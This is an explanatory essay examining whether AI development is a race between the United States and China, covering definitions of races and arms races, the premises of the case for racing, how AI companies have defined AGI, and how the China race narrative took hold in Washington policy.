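# Is AI a Race Between the United States and China? The Race Framing and Silicon Valley's Pursuit of AGI

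## What does it mean to call AI development a race?

The "AI race" is a common name for the competition to build and use increasingly capable artificial intelligence, above all between the United States and China. American politicians of both parties, technology executives and their lobbyists all use the phrase. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), by the American law professors Arbel and Tokson, quotes the plan's opening claim that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

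In the strongest versions of the idea, the race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ, and Rendall and colleagues use the most competent humans as the standard. Superintelligence would be far more capable than any human in nearly every field, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade.

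A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run such models. Discussions of an AI race often mention compute because, for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved performance by using more data and computing power. Governments can count chips and data centres, subsidise them, or try to keep them from a rival, which is much harder to do with ideas.

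### What a race needs

An ordinary race has competitors who want the same thing, a finish line, and a prize that depends on the order in which they finish. Carmakers compete fiercely, but they are not in a race of this kind because their competition has no finish line and the firm in third place still sells cars. The space race comes closer because everyone could see when one side had put people on the Moon. The Action Plan explicitly invokes that precedent.

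Some definitions also specify who gets the benefits. EA Forum's *AI race*, an entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines an AI race as a competition between rival teams to develop advanced AI first. The entry classes it as a technology race with a "winner-take-all" structure, in which the first team gets all or most of the benefits. Anyone who uses the phrase in this sense is therefore making a claim about how the benefits of AI will be distributed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes a critic's remark that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, so whether the term fits also depends on what each competitor is trying to do.

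### Three contests under one word

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies compete with each other for the best model, the most customers and the researchers who can supply both, and they would do so even if China had no AI industry. The critic in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* holds that this is the only race to AGI, and that it is mostly between American firms. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington policy institute, thinks revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of who is ahead in this race.

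Countries also compete for economic strength, and in that competition who invents a system matters less than who puts it to work. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, accepts that nations may well be in this kind of technology race. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses the industrial revolution to show how much such a race can matter. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7 percent in Russia, which industrialised late. China's share of the world's manufacturing output fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6 percent in 1900. These differences built up over decades, and Britain and Germany both gained, so "race" here has a looser meaning than a contest to reach a finish line first.

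It is hard to say which country leads. Governments often use indexes that rank countries by their readiness for AI, but Chatham House, a London think tank, found these to be poor measures. One index gave ten indicators equal weight, so having a national AI strategy counted as much as the share of the population using the internet.

The two countries' armed forces also compete to use AI for intelligence, planning, cyber operations and weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "speed wins" in this contest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the military race separately from the corporate race because the fear of losing a war creates different pressures from the fear of losing a market.

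In public argument, people often treat the three contests as one. Arbel and Tokson quote a technology lobbyist who opposed separate AI laws in each American state because "we're in a race with China" and such laws would slow the country down. Those laws would regulate companies that sell products to Americans. Whether they would also affect the balance of military power is a separate question, which is easy to miss when everything is called a "race". Some analysts do think the contests merge for the leading countries. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes AI as "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for everyone else.

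### How an arms race differs

"Arms race" is an older term with a narrower meaning. Lewis traces its prominence to the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals built warships against each other. The term became prominent again with German rearmament in the 1930s and with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s. In each case one side built and the others responded, and an observer could estimate who was ahead by counting battleships or missiles. Unlike an ordinary race, an arms race has no finish line and can keep escalating for as long as both sides keep paying for it.

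Scholars have never settled on one definition of an arms race, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Scharre uses the one political scientist Michael Wallace gave in 1979, which requires abnormal and simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by the rivalry itself. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25 percent.

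Scharre argues that AI does not qualify as an arms race for two reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile. Economists at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) make the same comparison. Second, military spending on AI is too small. The United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but Bloomberg Government estimated American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of a defence budget of over $700 billion. Most investment in AI is private, and most of that is unrelated to weapons. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share of the defence budget at roughly 1 percent and called the contest with China an "adoption competition".

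The spending figures deserve some caution. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 percent a year. That is well above Wallace's threshold, but his threshold applies to a state's whole military budget, and AI funding is too small a share to change the total much. One count puts AI spending at $5 billion and another, a year later, at $800 million, mostly because the amount depends on what one labels AI. Scharre concedes this difficulty, but his conclusion about spending holds under either count.

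Scharre still sees reason to worry, but he thinks the better description is a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like threats to another, which then responds in kind. One danger is that events in a war could move too fast for either government to stop. If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions because they are faster, the other may feel it has to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Scharre compares this with the flash crashes that automated trading has caused in financial markets. Regulators can halt trading for a few minutes, but no regulator has authority over two states at war.

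Scharre also worries that militaries will put systems into service too quickly. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft, managers under schedule pressure ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 service members. This happened without competition from China. Scharre argues that armed forces already cut corners in peacetime and would cut more if they believed an enemy was about to get there first. According to a summary by CNAS (2019), his 2019 article argued that each country should worry less about falling behind than about the perception of a race leading everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

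### Talking about a race, running one, and winning one

Talk of an AI race may do damage whether or not the competitors are actually racing. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) was early to distinguish the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race, such as corner-cutting on safety and governance or a greater chance of conflict.

The race narrative can do harm before anyone speeds up. Chatham House complains that once people assume a race, they have little room to ask whether winning it would be good for everyone. The risks of the narrative and of an actual race also overlap. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, argues that the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". The evidence is therefore hard to interpret, because a developer who skips a safety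 test may be responding to a real rival or only to stories about one.

A third kind of risk comes from someone winning the race. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, a set of slides for a talk on racing and cooperation, listed "What if race is won?" among his concerns. He suggested that an AGI race might differ from today's many competitions, whose leaders change, because it might not have room for many winners and might give one party a lead nobody could challenge. This risk would remain even if every developer were careful and no war broke out along the way, because the world would still have to live with the winner.

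These dangers call for different remedies. More careful language might reduce the harm done by the race narrative, and agreements on testing might make an actual race less dangerous, but neither does much about the danger of a winner with unchecked power. Ó hÉigeartaigh raised other possibilities for addressing that danger, including a joint international project to develop AGI and a global agreement to share its benefits.

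### The case for racing, in five premises

Defenders of racing want to show that the United States should reach AGI as fast as it can, and should accept risks and forgo rules that it would otherwise want, because the alternative is that China gets there first. This is a stronger claim than "AI matters" or "America should compete". Few speeches lay out the whole argument, but pieced together from what its defenders do say, it has five premises.

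1. AGI is a definite goal. There is a level of capability at which AI can do most of the intellectual work that people do, developers can aim at it, and the world will be able to tell when one of them has reached it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took this for granted in 2024 when it called for a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

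2. China is trying to reach it first. Beijing has announced that it means to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it has the engineers, the data and the state power to make the attempt. It will not stop because Americans do. Vice President Vance has warned that if the United States pauses for safety's sake, Americans could find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

3. The first to arrive gains lasting dominance. An AI system that can do AI research helps to build a better one, which helps to build a better one still, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few months could then widen until nobody can close it, and its holder might be able to find an enemy's missile submarines or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for such a lead is a decisive strategic advantage. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay that also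 takes the case for racing apart, notes that advocates seldom use his term. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote instead of "robust military superiority".

4. Going faster keeps the United States ahead. America leads today because its companies move quickly, and rules at home slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has favoured measures that both speed up American innovation and slow down rivals.

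5. The winner can control what it has built and will use it well. American developers will solve the remaining safety problems on the way, or will use their lead to solve them afterwards. An American victory would also put the technology in the hands of a democracy, which could then set terms for everyone else. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critical account of this reasoning, describes the bargain as temporary risk in exchange for a durable edge, from which the winner can later impose rules "from a position of strength". Amodei paired military superiority with a readiness to spread the benefits of powerful AI more widely.

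The conclusion needs all five. Without a definite goal, "first" has no clear meaning. If China is not trying to get to AGI first, the United States can slow down without losing the race to China. A short-lived advantage would still be worth something, but a government would weigh it against its drawbacks, as it does with medicines or cars. Moving faster doesn't help if China soon obtains each American advance. And a country that wins the race but cannot control its system, or that abuses the power it gains, has not obtained the outcome that justified the risks.

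Someone can reject several of the premises and still want the United States to take milder measures, such as funding research, protecting its laboratories from spies and restricting sales of advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson reject the race framing outright but agree that an American lead in AI is worth having.

An argument that needs five premises to be true is also weaker than it feels when each one seems likely. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, and the chances were independent, all five would hold about one time in three. The chances are not independent, however. Very rapid self-improvement would support the premise about lasting dominance, but it would also leave less time to learn how to control the resulting AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases its objection on a similar tension, arguing that the assumptions that might motivate a race to superintelligence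 also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

A defender can reply that if losing meant permanent subordination to a hostile power, even a one-in-three chance that the argument is right would be reason enough to race. The strength of that reply depends on how likely racing is to cause a disaster of its own, because a permanent loss of control over AI would also be bad enough to matter even at a modest probability.

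## Why did Silicon Valley make AGI its goal, and is it a definite one?

The easiest way to test whether AGI is a definite goal is to look at how the companies pursuing it use the term. Several have put it in mission statements, contracts and product launches, where a vague meaning causes practical problems.

### From a fringe term to a company mission

The goal of building machines with human-level intelligence is older than the term "AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) cites a 1955 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy and others as an early statement of it. The work proved much harder than the field's founders had hoped, and by the 1990s most researchers had settled for narrower problems such as recognising speech or playing chess. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper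 on emerging technology and international security. In the 2000s, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg adopted it for a return to the original goal, which many of their colleagues then considered faintly disreputable.

Legg co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and they meant from the start to build general intelligence. Google bought the company in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, in large part because Musk and Altman did not want one corporation to control such a technology. In an email to Musk that May, later revealed in a lawsuit, Altman argued that if advanced AI was coming anyway, someone other than Google should build it first. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over how to develop the technology safely. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Mark Zuckerberg announced in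 January 2024 that Meta would build general intelligence too.

OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, joined the race partly because their founders did not trust the companies already in it with AGI. Defenders of racing now make the same argument about China, but people in California were making it before China published its national AI plan in 2017.

The goal of AGI also helped with raising money. OpenAI needed far more computing power than donations could buy, and in 2019 Microsoft invested in it. OpenAI explained at the time that building a product would have meant "changing our focus", so it would instead license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft (quoted in Willison, 2026). The deal therefore covered technologies developed on the way to AGI, but not AGI itself. By October 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion (Fortune, 2025).

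Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that AGI also appeals because many people want a unifying vision for the field. The goal also helps firms justify their budgets, because a firm pursuing AGI can point to every market at once, while a firm pursuing better translation can point only to the market for translation.

### The race among the companies

The clearest sign that the companies saw themselves as racing each other is OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018. In it, OpenAI worried about late-stage AGI development becoming "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The competitors OpenAI had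 in mind were other AGI projects, and the charter does not mention China or any other country.

The promise had weak points. OpenAI would presumably decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned. The promise also depended on the rival's odds of reaching AGI within two years, which no one can judge without agreeing on what AGI is. In a 2023 post on planning for AGI, OpenAI still cited the clause as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome.

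In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) no longer promised that OpenAI would stand aside for anyone. He made a much smaller commitment, saying he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the new document with the charter and noticed that the promise was missing. She also quoted a blog post from the same month in which Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring.

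OpenAI also rewrote its mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the company dropped the word "safely" when it restructured into a for-profit business. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found that by 2024 OpenAI had cut the text to one sentence about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity".

### What the "holy grail" comparison implies

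Creating AGI has long been the "holy grail" of many leading AI researchers, according to *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon.

The grail of medieval legend is a single object. A knight who finds it knows what it is, and it is so valuable that he shouldn't weigh it against the hardships of the quest. Comparing AGI to the grail therefore suggests that a system either is AGI or isn't, that one team will get there at a recognisable moment, and that almost any expense along the way is justified. Altman's comparison to the ring suggests the same things, but the ring also corrupts whoever holds it.

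Some of this reasoning appears in OpenAI's explanation of its spending. Altman concedes that "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird, and attributes it to the company's belief in a future of universal prosperity. A goal of unlimited value can justify a purchase of any size, but the people pursuing it need to be able to tell when they have reached it.

### Four definitions and the tests they imply

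OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, someone would have to list the kinds of work people are paid for, weight them by value, and compare AI systems with the people who do them. The charter leaves these choices open. Nursing, driving lorries and building houses are valuable work, so a system without a body might never qualify. Fortune gives OpenAI's public definition as performing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. That version leaves out manual work and lowers the standard from beating people to matching them, so a system could easily meet it years before meeting the charter's.

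Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI instead of a single threshold. According to a summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an "Emerging" AGI is roughly equal to an unskilled person. A "Competent" one performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Generality is rated separately, so AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a virtuoso but a narrow one. Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the tasks should cover a wide range of non-physical skills, including "metacognitive" ones such as planning and self-evaluation. Testing a system this way requires choosing the tasks and finding skilled adults to compare it with. The chatbots of 2024 already counted as "Emerging AGI", so whether AGI has arrived depends on which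 level is meant.

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition of AGI they could enforce, because under their partnership Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between them contained a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this figure as an addition to the definition in OpenAI's charter, not a replacement for it. A profit threshold is measurable, but profits depend on prices, costs and competitors as well as on what a system can do, so OpenAI could pass or fail the test for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

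OpenAI and Microsoft kept revising their agreement. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and according to Fortune, Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. That month, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any such declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and could now pursue AGI on its own. OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI.

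In April 2026 the companies removed that link too. Microsoft announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison took to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. Few organisations had more money at stake in the definition of AGI than these two. They tried a profit threshold and then a panel of experts before making the payments independent of AGI.

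*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace the argument over what counts as AGI with a score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten broad abilities, worth 10 points each, derived from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. The researchers adapted tests designed for people to measure each ability. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

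A score of 100% is a much clearer finish line than anything in the charter, but the scoring has some odd results. A system that was perfect at everything except storing new memories would score 90%, even though an employee who could not remember last week would struggle in most jobs. The mathematics section stops at calculus and GPT-5 has already passed it, so no discovery in higher mathematics could raise the score. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that the score does not directly predict automation. A country might therefore gain a large economic or military advantage at 80%, or reach 100% and see little change.

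### Would GPT-6 Astra count?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but would leave users to decide whether Astra met the definition, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, thought Huang's claim sounded like marketing. It also criticised Marcus, who had helped write the 2025 scoring proposal but was now arguing from a more demanding list of ten requirements he had drawn up for a bet.

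Much of the excitement concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation made up of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win. People can solve all of the games. A model's result depends heavily on the "harness", the software that connects it to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

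ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to see how many actions people need. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a comment OpenAI published on its launch page.

But ARC Prize also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a small part of that. They have fixed rules and definite goals, which tasks outside a game seldom have. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, where Astra fell well short of a full score.

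To meet the charter's definition, Astra would have to outperform people at most valuable work with a high degree of autonomy. The games are weak evidence of that, because hardly anyone earns a living by playing them. Astra almost certainly doesn't qualify if manual work counts. Brockman's view is easier to defend if only cognitive work does, though a benchmark of puzzle games still wouldn't establish it.

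Astra is surely at least "Emerging" on DeepMind's scale. Before Astra's release, Todd noted that even the 2025 update of the DeepMind paper rated existing systems only "Emerging", and that Hassabis had said in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years". Astra's efficiency in unfamiliar games strengthens the case for "Competent", but ARC Prize compared it with ordinary members of the public, and the scale requires a comparison with skilled adults over a wide range of tasks.

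The reported profit threshold comes closest to clearly ruling out Astra as AGI. When The Information described it, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. But the reported wording requires the *ability* to generate $100 billion, not money already earned, which leaves much of the vagueness the number was supposed to remove. If Willison is right about the April agreement, Brockman calling Astra AGI would not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

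On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, ARC-AGI-3 relates most directly to "on-the-spot reasoning", for which GPT-5 received 7 points out of 10. A full score there would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 60%. Astra has probably improved on GPT-5 in other areas too, but to reach 100% it would need to retain new knowledge as reliably as a well-educated adult. The wide gap between its results on the two harnesses suggests that it still relies on outside software to keep track of what it has worked out.

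More testing might settle some of these cases, but not which definition to use. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI". He thinks the "general" in the name probably means there will never be a single test.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Horowitz and Kahn think any policy built around reaching AGI is inherently dubious because "no one agrees on where the finish line is". They expect AI to advance through many separate innovations that countries then have to put to use, and they want the United States to treat the competition with China as "a marathon, not a sprint". In August 2025, Altman himself said AGI was "not a useful concept".

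Part of their case is now dated. They pointed to the shallow reasoning and brittle generalisation of the models of 2025, but a year later Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need. Their argument about definitions has held up better. If OpenAI and Microsoft could not settle on a lasting test for AGI, the US and Chinese governments have little prospect of agreeing on who got there first, especially as they may not mean the same thing by the term.

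Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the disagreement reflects a conflict of values that better wording would not resolve. A definition based on economic value expresses a different view of what AI is for than one based on human cognition. Using the same word makes people seem to share a goal when they do not, which the paper calls an "illusion of consensus". The paper also describes a "generality debt", in which researchers use the promise of a general tool to postpone deciding what it should do and for whom. It recommends that the field pursue many specific goals instead of a single grand one.

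Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that defining AGI more carefully is enough, though they credit the DeepMind researchers with a thoughtful attempt. People often adopt AGI as a goal because it gives the whole field a single vision, so splitting it into several specific goals would defeat the purpose. The term would also still excite people, however cautiously researchers used it. If the field must have one overarching goal, they would choose "supporting and benefiting human beings". Nobody could claim to have reached that goal first, though it is no easier to measure than AGI.

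The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AGI is a milestone. In an essay summarised by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they argued that AI's important effects will come from its long-term spread through society rather than from a sudden breakthrough. This objection would stand even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI, because meeting that definition would not immediately change how hospitals and factories work.

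The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025), dismissing "artificial intelligence" itself as a marketing term. Bender has long argued that language models produce plausible text without understanding it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the promise of AGI "just over the horizon" distorts debates about what AI is doing to society now. Even if Bender is right that Astra understands nothing, that is a poor reason to expect such systems to fail at unfamiliar tasks, since Astra has succeeded at quite a few.

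### A vague threshold and real progress

Defenders of racing can accept much of this criticism, because AI systems may become capable enough to change the balance of power without crossing an agreed line. Children similarly grow up without becoming adults on any identifiable day.

Measurements from 2026 support the claim that AI capabilities are growing. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, and Astra then scored 62.7% on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. Comparing scores on the same harness still shows an eightfold increase. ARC Prize had expected people to remain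 more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could solve the benchmark's games, but Astra proved this wrong.

However, a single benchmark can make progress look faster than it is. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model works out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A modest improvement in working out the rules could therefore raise the score very sharply.

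Besides growth, the premise requires that the world be able to tell when someone has reached AGI. Hendrycks himself has offered a position that is easier to defend. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, accepts that there is "no clear finish line" for AGI because different abilities will emerge at different times. An AI system might threaten national security and still be unable to fold clothes. The paper proposes that governments watch for specific abilities instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

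Each of these is easier to test for than AGI. But they may arrive in different years and from different developers, so one country could be first in cyberattacks and another in AI research. Expert-level virology is also at least as much a danger for governments to guard against as a capability to gain. Autonomous AI research fits the case for racing best, because a developer that had it might use it to pull further ahead. Someone who defends racing toward that instead of AGI has a reasonably definite goal, but their case then depends almost entirely on how large the resulting lead would be and how long it would last.

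## How did the idea of a race with China take hold in Washington, and what has it justified?

Officials in Washington began to worry about losing an AI race in 2017, when few of them had any opinion about AGI. That July, China's State Council set its 2030 goal in the New Generation AI Development Plan. American defence and technology circles noticed immediately, according to Transformer, whose history of the race narrative draws on joint research with Ó hÉigeartaigh. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

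That year, according to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Years afterwards, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI strategy, wrote in The Wire China that they still saw no sign of such a project.

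In 2018, senators questioned Zuckerberg about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. He warned them that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to court the Chinese government.

Companies that sold software to the Pentagon also warned about China. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said either America would own AI or China and Russia would. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

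The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, gave the argument official standing in 2021. The commissioners, many of them from the industry, warned that the United States was underprepared to compete with China. They recommended more federal research funding, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial developers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

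In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those rules a year later. According to a WIRED investigation that Transformer cites, a small group of officials who knew each other from a Georgetown University think tank and the White House science office did much of the work behind the controls. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied risks of human extinction at Oxford and served on Schmidt's commission.

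It is unclear how much AGI concerned these officials. Transformer attributes the controls partly to fear of China getting AGI first. But it also reports that AGI became a serious concern in the administration only after ChatGPT, which came out a month after the controls. The Commerce Department's stated reasons were weapons, military planning and surveillance. American restrictions on Chinese technology also began earlier. Fudan University's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong, traces them to the first Trump administration, which put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist. The AGI race gave Washington a new reason for a policy it had already started.

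### Two essays and a Manhattan Project

In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner set out the case for an AGI race in detail. He extrapolated from growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency to conclude that AGI was plausible by 2027. He argued that a developer could then run many copies of the system as AI researchers, which might make a decade of progress in a year. The resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to realise this eventually and make an all-out effort of its own, and he wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake".

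Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to spend at least a trillion dollars on computing clusters and power plants, protect its laboratories from spies, and eventually bring AGI development into a government project. He also argued that a large lead would make AGI safer, because a country two years ahead could stop for several months to solve a safety problem, while one two months ahead would feel it had to press on. This argument only works if the leader is willing to give up part of its lead, and much of his essay is about how dangerous that would be.

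Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October, is mostly about the good that AI could do, such as curing diseases. But Amodei saw no reason to expect that AI would favour democracy by default, and he proposed an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly while keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from its rivals. It would use the resulting military superiority as leverage, and offer a share of AI's economic benefits to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that even hostile governments would eventually prefer this bargain to continuing to compete.

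Aschenbrenner envisioned a national project, while Amodei envisioned an alliance and gave more thought to what everyone else would get. Both wanted the United States to speed up while denying chips to China, and both plans require a lead that lasts long enough to use. If China could match the alliance's systems within months, it would have little reason to accept Amodei's terms.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Altman had reportedly used the same comparison in 2017 to describe what China was doing. Within days of the commission's report, the journalist Garrison Lovely published an essay titled "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race", which Rendall and colleagues cite in discussing the race narrative.

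By then the Biden administration needed little persuading. Transformer recounts that Axios reporters found every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". In January 2025, days before leaving office, the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to most of the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule's aim as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to countries and companies that accepted certain security conditions.

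### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that was competitive with American systems while using a small fraction of the compute people had assumed such systems needed. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that efficient models would reduce demand for its chips. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, told the Senate that people were calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

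Also on 20 January, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had required some developers to report on safety. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 proved Trump right, because Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But Trump had decided to revoke the order before anyone in Washington had reacted to R1, so Sacks was justifying the decision after the fact.

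*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares discussions of DeepSeek in American government documents, in Chinese state media, on Reddit and on the Chinese platform Zhihu in the months after the release. One of its examples is the Nvidia H800, the chip on which DeepSeek trained the model. Nvidia designed the H800, a weaker version of an American chip, to be legal to sell in China.

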